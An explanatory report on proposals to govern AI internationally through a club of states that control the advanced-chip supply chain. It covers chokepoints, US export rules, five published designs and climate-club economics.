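# Clubs of chip-supplying states as the binding core of international AI governance

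## What is a club of chip-supplying states, and what gives it leverage?

A club of chip-supplying states is a proposed way to govern artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. The few states whose companies make the most advanced AI chips, or the machines and materials needed to produce them, would commit to common safety rules and sell those chips only to countries that also follow the rules. Work that doesn't need this enforcement, such as assessing the science of AI risk or helping poorer countries build expertise, would stay with bodies open to every state, above all the United Nations. Nobody had founded such a club by December 2026. The closest existing arrangement is an American-led declaration of December 2025 on the chip supply chain, which *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, classifies as a non-binding statement of intent.

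### The basic design

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Advanced AI chips are the latest generations of data-centre processors, which developers use for the most capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

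AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Once data or algorithms are published, anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to stop the RSA encryption algorithm from spreading. Inspectors can count chips, whoever holds them can deny others access, and while one company is computing on a chip, nobody else can. Large collections of chips also need buildings and power supplies that show up on satellite images, although Sastry and colleagues concede that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial plants.

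The chip supply chain is also unusual in having chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A supplier state is one whose territory or firms hold a chokepoint in making advanced AI chips. Taiwan counts as one here, although most governments do not recognise it as a state.

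In economics, a club is a voluntary group whose members accept obligations in return for benefits that the group can withhold from outsiders. Members of a tennis club, for example, pay dues and follow the rules in return for use of the courts. The courts are a club good, a benefit that members share and outsiders can be denied. Clean air would make a poor club good because nobody can be kept from breathing it. Access to advanced AI chips is a plausible club good because states can withhold it through export controls, which are national rules that forbid certain goods or technology to leave the country without a licence. An American exporter, for instance, needs a licence to ship Nvidia's most powerful processors to China.

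The core is the small group of states with binding obligations, and the outer layer consists of broader bodies with weaker obligations. The core's members might require an independent safety test before anyone trains a model above a certain size, and refuse chips to any country that lets developers skip the test. The outer layer would include a United Nations panel that publishes a yearly assessment of AI risks, which governments may ignore. Diplomats call such a core minilateral, meaning that it involves the smallest group of states able to act effectively on a problem. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses the word for small networks of states that pool their separate strengths in the supply chain.

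A universal treaty offers every country the same terms, so it needs the consent of governments with very different aims, and a government that dislikes the terms can usually stay out without losing much. National regulation is backed by courts and fines, but it mostly ends at the border, and a developer who finds the rules too strict can build elsewhere. In the club design, a few governments make the safety rules binding through national law and use the chip trade to extend them abroad. A country outside the core would accept the rules because it wants the chips. Whether enough countries would want them badly enough depends on how hard the chips are to get from anyone else, which in turn depends on how they are made.

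### How an AI chip is made

Chip production starts with design, in which engineers arrange tens of billions of transistors in a pattern suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of the leading designers are American. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts its share of the world's total AI compute at over 60%, a wider count that includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves and a small share for Huawei of China. The research group Epoch AI estimates on its page *AI chips* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s.

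Chip designers use electronic design automation software to lay out and check circuits far too large to draw by hand. Synopsys and Cadence of the United States lead this market together with Siemens of Germany, whose business in the field began as the American company Mentor Graphics. The United States has already restricted China's access to this software, which Liu cites as an example of a trade link used as a weapon.

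A lithography machine uses light to project the chip's pattern onto a silicon disc, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which glass lenses absorb, so the machine uses mirrors instead. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, an ASML subsidiary makes the light source in California, and ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands. No other company sells an EUV machine. Sastry and colleagues write that developing it took several decades and billions of dollars. They also record a dissenting view that factories could make high-end chips without EUV, but significantly less efficiently. Chip factories also need many other machines to deposit, etch and measure each layer, which come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

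Japan is strong in silicon discs, called wafers, and in the chemicals that react to the light. Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest wafer makers, and the Elcano Royal Institute ranks Japan first in ultra-pure materials generally. Further upstream, other countries depend on China, which mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90%, according to the same institute. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that over 5% of the equipment and materials bought by American chipmakers originate there. China is therefore technically a supplier state too, and it acted as one in 2023 when it put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. But China also depends on other countries. Liu notes that it is the top producer of raw silicon but that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon it used.

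Fabrication is the most concentrated step in the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, it already had about 90% of the foundry market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung of South Korea had the other 10%. The AI processors of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from TSMC's "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" lines. Those numbers are labels for generations of technology and no longer correspond to the size of any feature on the chip.

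A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so memory makers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor. The capacity of this high-bandwidth memory limits how much of a large model can sit close to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

Ordinary chip packaging, in which a plant encases and tests a finished chip, takes place mainly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico, so it may give no single country much leverage. AI processors need a more difficult process, and the one Epoch AI tracks, known as CoWoS, attaches several processor dies and several memory stacks to a single base. TSMC does this in the same place where it makes the processor dies, so it controls two consecutive steps of production.

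In the last step, manufacturers build servers by mounting the packaged processors on boards, fitting the boards into racks and wiring thousands of them together. Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan do much of this work, in plants that stretch from Taiwan to Mexico, and American firms such as Dell and Supermicro sell finished systems. Too many companies can assemble a server for this step to be a chokepoint. It also makes chips harder to track, because they pass from a few producers to many buyers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centres, largely because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

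### Why one step can stop the rest

Each finished AI processor needs processor dies, stacks of memory and time on a packaging line, and none of these can substitute for another. If a country could obtain dies for ten million processors, packaging for eight million and memory for two million, it could make only two million processors. The scarcest input limits output, so whoever cuts off one input in effect stops production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share at perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

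The number of states a club would need to deny access also depends on the step in the supply chain. For EUV machines, a refusal by the Dutch government is enough. For high-bandwidth memory, Seoul and Washington would both have to refuse, since a buyer turned away by SK Hynix would go to Micron. Offering access takes nearly all the supplying states. The Netherlands, for example, can withhold lithography machines, but it cannot on its own promise anyone a working AI processor.

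The Elcano Royal Institute finds more than 50 points along the chip supply chain at which a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Whether each point is a real chokepoint depends on how fast other suppliers, or new ones, could grow. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea, which had depended on them, built up its own producers. Liu treats the episode as a warning about what happens to a supply chain after a government uses it for coercion. ASML's position looks much sturdier, because a rival would have to repeat decades of development. Most other steps fall somewhere between these two cases, and market share alone is not enough to place them.

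Chips also go out of date, which helps the supplier. Over the period that Sastry and colleagues review, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, so a country stuck with four-year-old processors gets a third or a quarter as much for its money as one that buys new. The world's total stock of computing power grows faster still, because companies buy more chips as well as better ones. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer Epoch AI estimate, from October 2026, is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

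Even at the slower growth rate, a country whose deliveries stop quickly falls behind. Suppose it holds 10% of the world's AI compute at that point, and the world total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. Its share falls to 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and about 0.6% after three, even if all its chips keep running. Buyers must therefore keep buying to maintain their share, and a supplier can attach conditions to each new purchase. This leverage is limited because the country keeps its existing computing power even as it falls behind the frontier. It can still use its old chips for anything they could do before, including running models that some people consider dangerous.

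### How American rules reach foreign-made goods

Most of the steps above take place outside the United States, in foreign-owned factories, but American export law still covers many of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, relies on the foreign direct product rule.

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the country. Controls can also cover foreign goods that contain American parts, usually once those parts exceed a set share of the product's value. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under American jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it is made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product.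 For example, a Chinese company might design a processor and have TSMC make it in Taiwan. If the factory's etching machines are direct products of the specified American technology, TSMC may need an American licence to send the processor to China, even though the transaction takes place entirely outside the United States.

The foreign direct product rule lets Washington require a licence for products made abroad with American technology. Not every transaction needs one. Under the BIS text, once an item falls under American jurisdiction, its type, destination, user and purpose determine whether the seller must apply. The Elcano Royal Institute therefore overstates the rule when it describes it as a ban on selling China anything made with even a minimal amount of American technology. BIS has used this power on one step of the supply chain after another. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product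 Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created new rules of this kind for chipmaking equipment and brought high-bandwidth memory under control.

Until recently, a company barred from buying chips could often rent them in a third country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this, and BIS (2026) presents it as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipment. The following details come from a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Anyone who ships covered chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" starts at 12 million units of a performance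 score that BIS uses, or roughly 760 H100s. The requirement covers chips built into foreign-made equipment, because for this purpose the rule drops the usual exemption for small amounts of American content. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and that the Trump administration had never enforced.

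The United States can thus do a good part of a club's work alone. One reason for it to want partners is that the rule's reach depends on American technology. That reach shrinks whenever a foreign factory replaces its American tools, while a Dutch or Japanese licence requirement would still apply to Dutch or Japanese machines. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments have so far accepted a significant share of the conditions that Washington set. A safety club would also have a different purpose from the current controls. Morrison Foerster reads the controls since October 2022 as an effort to limit the compute available to companies based in China, for military and economic reasons. Exporters now check where the customer and its parent company have their headquarters. In a safety club, they would check whether the customer's country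 follows the agreed rules, and a country could change the result by changing its conduct. Governments already have the legal means to refuse a sale, but they have not agreed on a set of safety conditions for doing so.

### Where the computing power is

Supplying chips is different from owning them. The most often quoted ownership figures come from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the website of Oxford's AI governance institute. It puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In H100 equivalents, a unit that allows different chip models to be added together, the memo's totals are 1,079,000 for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China, and only 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined.

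These percentages come from Epoch AI's May 2025 list of individually known computing clusters, which left out most of the world's AI chips. The memo's three counts add up to about 1.4 million H100s, whereas Stanford HAI's 2026 index estimates 17.1 million worldwide, and a few months' growth cannot explain a twelvefold gap. The missing chips may not be spread evenly, either. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data for its own charts, warns that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

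Estimates that Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026 avoid this problem by using customs records and domestic production. They put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The difference from the earlier count's 15% does not show a decline in China's share, because the two methods count different things. Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

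A processor's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. A company in Jakarta can rent processors in Texas, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions against equating the country that hosts a machine with the country that benefits from it. Ownership is just as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that in 2027 the United States will have seven times as much compute installed as Chinese firms can access from all sources if Washington lets them rent through American cloud companies, and twelve times as much if it enforces its controls strictly.

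By these counts, the United States has nearly three-quarters of the compute but depends on Taiwan to make the chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control chokepoints in the supply chain but appear to have very little of the compute. A club without the United States would have to threaten to withhold chips that American companies designed from its own best customer. If the United States joined and applied the common rules to its own companies, those rules would cover most of the world's AI compute before the club refused chips to anyone. On present figures, the obligations members accept for themselves would cover far more compute than the conditions they set for outsiders. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating compute in fewer countries also reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a verification system needs.

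## What have its advocates proposed?

Five designs published between July 2024 and June 2026 link access to advanced chips with AI safety rules. None is government policy. All five are based on the idea that hardware is a part of AI that states can control, but they differ on which states should control it. Two rely on the United States and its allies, one on a wider coalition of democracies, and one on the United States and China together. The fifth doesn't name a group of supplier states.

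### Chips for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would use its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and limit the dangers. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes something similar for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, would build the club around the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, which he says contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. Most other states could join if they accepted all of its terms.

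The package has three commitments: safety regulation, benefit-sharing and nonproliferation. Under the first, each member would hold frontier systems developed or used on its territory to common standards. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or an AI agent that its operators can't control. Developers would test a model for specific dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If it had none, the club would leave it to national law. O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open, partly because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems.

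Under benefit-sharing, the states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that help the others, especially members in the Global South. O'Keefe's examples are subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, investment in local skills and infrastructure, and cash. He wants the recipients to decide what would make the deal attractive and to help shape the whole agreement from the start. He wants this partly on moral grounds and partly because some poorer countries feel that similar programmes at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, have delivered less than was promised, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

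A state that receives chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could leave the club and keep them. O'Keefe says the programmes must survive such a defection but does not work out how. A member could easily cut off access to a model that runs in its own data centre, but a government worried about dependence would probably most want a data centre on its own soil, which is much harder to take back.

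Nonproliferation means keeping high-risk systems from non-members. Members would protect model weights from theft and coordinate their export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs. Later they could extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe expects the early version to look much like CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. He also suggests formal procedures to keep the stronger members, in practice mainly the United States, from acting alone.

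The commitments depend on one another. Safety testing takes money and time, so a developer might move to a country that doesn't require it. Nonproliferation makes that move less useful because the country would have no advanced chips to offer. Benefit-sharing compensates members for regulating and for enforcing the controls. Without it, many governments would see little difference between the club and the restrictions Washington already applies.

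O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international regulator govern their AI industries directly, and proposes that a central organisation publish standards for each government to write into its own law. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, works this way. The AI organisation's experts would inspect members, members would assess each other, and powerful states would also use their own intelligence services and police. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe doesn't specify who would decide on an expulsion. The threat would also matter much less to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, than to a member that only buys them.

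He acknowledges other gaps. Nobody knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and arms control bodies are often short of money. The scheme probably works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own systems for national security, or wants to protect a favoured company, may not apply the rules strictly.

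O'Keefe also leaves open whether non-democracies could join. He thinks promoting democratic uses of AI should be a core American goal, but the dangers will probably cross political divides. China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and if it succeeds, he writes, China's absence would seriously weaken the scheme. The supplier states could demand the most from China now, while it still needs their chips, but admitting it becomes pressing only once it can manage without them.

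### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) addresses how a state would earn the right to buy chips. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote it in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. He models his proposal on the division of labour in nuclear trade. The IAEA sets safeguards and checks compliance. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in Belfield's summary, stops parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that have not been found compliant.

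Under one proposal, an International AI Agency would set standards for frontier development, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits. The parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that the agency's process had not found compliant. The agency would therefore need no power over trade, and the supplier states would not have to judge every customer themselves.

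Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part in the agreement. Participants would track their chips and bring their national rules into line with the agency's standards. Belfield expects those rules to grow stricter over time. At first, developers would have to notify the government before a very large training run. Eventually, they might need its approval both to begin the run and to release the model. He uses 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps, as the threshold for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise.

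An excluded country could still buy most kinds of chip. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A country could also regain access by complying. He thinks supplier states would join partly out of self-interest. If they regulate their own developers, they won't want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules.

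Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Chipmakers give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Auditors check sellers and data centres at random. Because a frontier training run needs so many chips, Belfield thinks random checks would probably reveal a large diversion.
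3. Participating states require security features in the hardware, such as a way to confirm a chip's location.
4. The participants refuse to let states outside the International AI Agency build up large stocks of the chips.

The first three phases would make the present export controls harder to evade, and Washington and its allies could carry them out without agreeing on safety standards. The safety club begins only in the fourth phase. Belfield sees this order as an advantage because governments can strengthen controls they already want and put off the harder decision. They could also stop after the third phase, with a better system for tracking chips and keeping them from China but no safety rules.

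Belfield considers three objections. The first is that controls encourage evasion through smuggling, training methods that need less compute, and domestic chip industries in the excluded countries. He replies that the existing controls already create these incentives, that most assessments find little smuggling, and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. Epoch AI's newer estimates support only part of this reply. Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia, but smuggled chips may account for about a third of China's total. Belfield accepts elsewhere in the paper that significant advances in methods that need less compute would weaken the case for his whole approach.

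Critics of the NPT say that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He expects the same complaint about chips, and he mostly concedes it. Large importers without effective AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent losing access to chips. His design softens the division by letting states qualify if they change their rules, and by giving the agency a duty to spread the benefits of AI as well as to police it.

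The last objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield answers that the existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access. But China would regain access only if the agency admitted it, because in phase four a state outside the agency cannot build up a large stock of chips. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

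### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues for a coalition largely on grounds of military and political power. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic strength, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. For both reasons, he wants the most powerful states to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against AI-driven repression.

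The coalition would start with democracies that already have similar values. Other countries could join later if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. Amodei wants to expand and tighten American export controls, and calls the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, both pending when he wrote, a good first step.

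Members would also coordinate their safety rules. The national system he recommends would require independent tests of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. Governments could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei's proposed club would cover much more than safety. Members would help defend each other, including with AI-powered drones and shared intelligence. They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, spread AI's economic benefits, and cooperate if AI causes widespread unemployment. O'Keefe and Belfield propose obligations more closely tied to frontier AI itself. A government might agree to test its companies' models but refuse to join a military partnership or accept conditions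 on how it polices its citizens. But Amodei also offers members more in return, and some governments might value a promise of defence more than a supply of chips.

Amodei's proposal leaves unclear what neutral countries would lose. He writes in general terms of denying the supply chain to those outside the coalition, but he specifically recommends denying chips and equipment to adversaries. Either version would cut off China, but the choice between them would determine whether a country such as Indonesia, which might be neither a member nor an adversary, could buy chips at all.

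Amodei describes coordination among sovereign states, and his essay proposes no central agency, inspections or procedure for expulsion. Members would therefore have to agree on who decides whether a country meets the standards and what happens when one stops meeting them. If some powerful states never join, he wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" them. This would slow their AI development, but it would not subject their models to any safety rules. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain commercially from the controls he recommends.

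### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, wants to stop the building of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt progress towards such AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers can make it safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its text is only an illustration and that its writers are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

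The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council. The council would need consensus for any new measure, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body beneath it. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the treaty, and the council could also add members. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would begin without a seat, although the treaty relies on control of chipmaking machines and memory made by their companies. Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

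The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold for Belfield's extra scrutiny, and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

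Parties would also stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduces the computation needed to train it. Scher and colleagues justify this by estimating that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years, and a limit on hardware would gradually lose its effect. The other four proposals do not restrict this research, so they all face this problem to some degree.

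Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead. Sales to non-parties would face a "presumption of denial", meaning that the technical body would refuse them unless it found a reason to make an exception. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, would need the council's unanimous approval. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory lasts much longer, and a state might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

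Non-parties would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology dates from about 2011, and the category includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so exclusion could hurt non-parties far more than under Belfield's plan. According to the notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, non-parties could still rent AI chips in member countries through the cloud, under monitoring, although the parties could ban this later.

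If a state broke the rules, the council could impose closer monitoring, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. As a last resort, parties could also take these actions against a non-party that was trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that signatories would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but would have to help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct them. A state that stays out of a club only loses the benefits, whereas this treaty would threaten force against any state that pursued superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. The listed penalties do not include expulsion, which would make little sense because it would free the offender from inspection.

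Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they describe many of its numbers as best guesses. They suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Unlike the designs led by American allies, theirs would not leave a powerful China outside the rules, but it would require the two main rivals in AI to agree on almost everything the council does.

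### Safety conditions built into the chip

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the position of countries that have few chips. Many of these countries rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. He argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored systems, and regulators will see less than before.

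He proposes attaching the safety conditions to the chip itself. Manufacturers would add tamper-resistant modules that let an authority check how a chip is being used, and governments would give those manufacturers wider access to export markets in return. Even an adversary could use the chips, subject to the built-in rules, whereas the other proposals mostly base access on which country is buying.

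Gomes would begin with three light rules, none of which would limit what a developer may train. The hardware would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and report regularly that it was following the rules. Governments could add stricter rules later through multilateral negotiation.

Gomes suggests that regional bodies do much of the checking, through certifying authorities under organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. These authorities would verify compliance, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Development banks could pay for early projects in health or education, and smaller countries could share technical staff. Otherwise, Gomes warns, the Global South would have to use a checking system it has no power to govern.

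Penalties would rise in steps. A first violation would bring closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem. If the violation continued, the violator would lose its certification. Serious or repeated cases would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and participating states might respond with export controls and cut off access to supervised computing power. Gomes notes that the international body could not impose export controls itself, so the final penalty would depend on supplier states, though he does not name a core group of them. He also does not explain what would happen if a regional authority certified a buyer but Washington refused the licence.

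Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technology. He expects manufacturers to prefer one international standard to a patchwork, noting that 42 American states introduced AI bills in 2025. He also finds precedents for conditional access. Since 2007, an American programme has let approved foreign buyers import certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each purchase, provided they accept monitoring. A less encouraging precedent is the arrangement of August 2025, in which the American government let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and MI308 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. It shows that the government will set conditions on chip sales, but this condition was a payment unrelated to safety. Chips already in use are another difficulty, since many would run for years without the new modules.

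### The five designs compared

Advocates disagree most about China. Amodei would exclude it unless it changed, Belfield expects it to remain outside, O'Keefe leaves the question open, and Scher and colleagues would make it a joint leader. Gomes would allow even adversaries to receive supervised chips.

| Proposal | Core | What members must do | What outsiders lose | Entry and penalties | Main open question |
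|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | The United States and its democratic allies | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, coordinate export controls | Advanced chips, and possibly large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Open to most states that accept the package; expulsion for breaking the rules | Whether to admit non-democracies, including China |
| Belfield | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Follow the agency's standards, track chips, refuse large exports to non-compliant states | Large purchases of state-of-the-art AI chips | A finding of compliance under the agency's safeguards; loss of access until a state complies again | Whether China could ever qualify |
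| Amodei | Democracies with similar values | Share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend each other, reject AI-powered repression | Chips and chipmaking equipment, at least for adversaries | Gradual growth as more states meet the standards; no expulsion procedure | Who judges compliance, and how to treat neutral states |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Stop large training runs and some research, accept inspections | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other advanced chips, unless the technical body makes an exception | Open to as many states as possible; penalties up to sanctions and force | Whether the political will could emerge |
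| Gomes | None named | Use chips with built-in checks and report on compliance | Supervised computing power, after serious or repeated violations | Certification through regional bodies; penalties that rise in steps | Whether manufacturers and the leading AI states would take part |

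## What does climate-club theory say about drawing in reluctant states?

Most of the chip proposals assume that reluctant states will accept burdensome rules to avoid exclusion. Climate economists have studied the same assumption for longer and have quantified it. In the best-known work, *Climate Clubs*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) argues that countries won't volunteer for a demanding climate agreement, but that many would join if its members put a small tariff on the exports of those that stay out. Later models support the basic idea but differ on how large the penalty has to be. No group of governments has yet tried the club Nordhaus describes.

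### What a club needs

Nordhaus gives four conditions for a successful club:

1. Members have something to share, such as a golf course or the protection of a military alliance.
2. Every member gains from the arrangement, even after paying its dues.
3. Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
4. Membership is stable, in the sense that nobody wants to leave.

Climate agreements struggle to exclude non-participants, because a country that refuses to cut its emissions still benefits when others cut theirs. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski distinguish two kinds of club. In a "Buchanan club", named after the economist James Buchanan, members join mainly to produce and share a club good, which only contributors can enjoy. In a "voluntary club", the main aim is a public good, which reaches everyone whether or not they contributed, so the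 temptation to free-ride can be strong. A climate club is a voluntary club, so its founders need to add a benefit or penalty that they can aim at individual countries.

### Why a country acting alone does too little

Nordhaus starts with a simple model in which countries differ only in size. The welfare of country *i* is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers from climate change:

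Wᵢ = Qᵢ − Aᵢ − Dᵢ = θᵢQ − αμᵢ²θᵢQ − γθᵢ(Eᵢ + E₋ᵢ)

The symbols are:

- Wᵢ is the country's welfare, Qᵢ its output, Aᵢ its spending on emission cuts (abatement) and Dᵢ its climate damage.
- Q is world output, and θᵢ is the country's share of it, so Qᵢ = θᵢQ.
- μᵢ is the fraction of its emissions that the country cuts, from 0 to 1.
- α sets how expensive cuts are. Because μᵢ is squared, cutting twice as much costs four times as much.
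- γ is the global social cost of carbon, the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world.
- Eᵢ is the country's own emissions, and E₋ᵢ is everyone else's.

The country bears only the fraction θᵢ of the damage from each tonne, wherever the tonne comes from. Its own emissions are Eᵢ = (1 − μᵢ)σθᵢQ, where σ is the quantity of emissions per unit of output before any cuts. Putting this into the welfare equation shows what happens when the country cuts slightly more. Its costs rise at the rate 2αμᵢθᵢQ, and its own damage falls at the rate γσθᵢ²Q. A self-interested government stops where the two are equal:

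2αμᵢθᵢQ = γσθᵢ²Q, so μᵢ = θᵢγσ/2α

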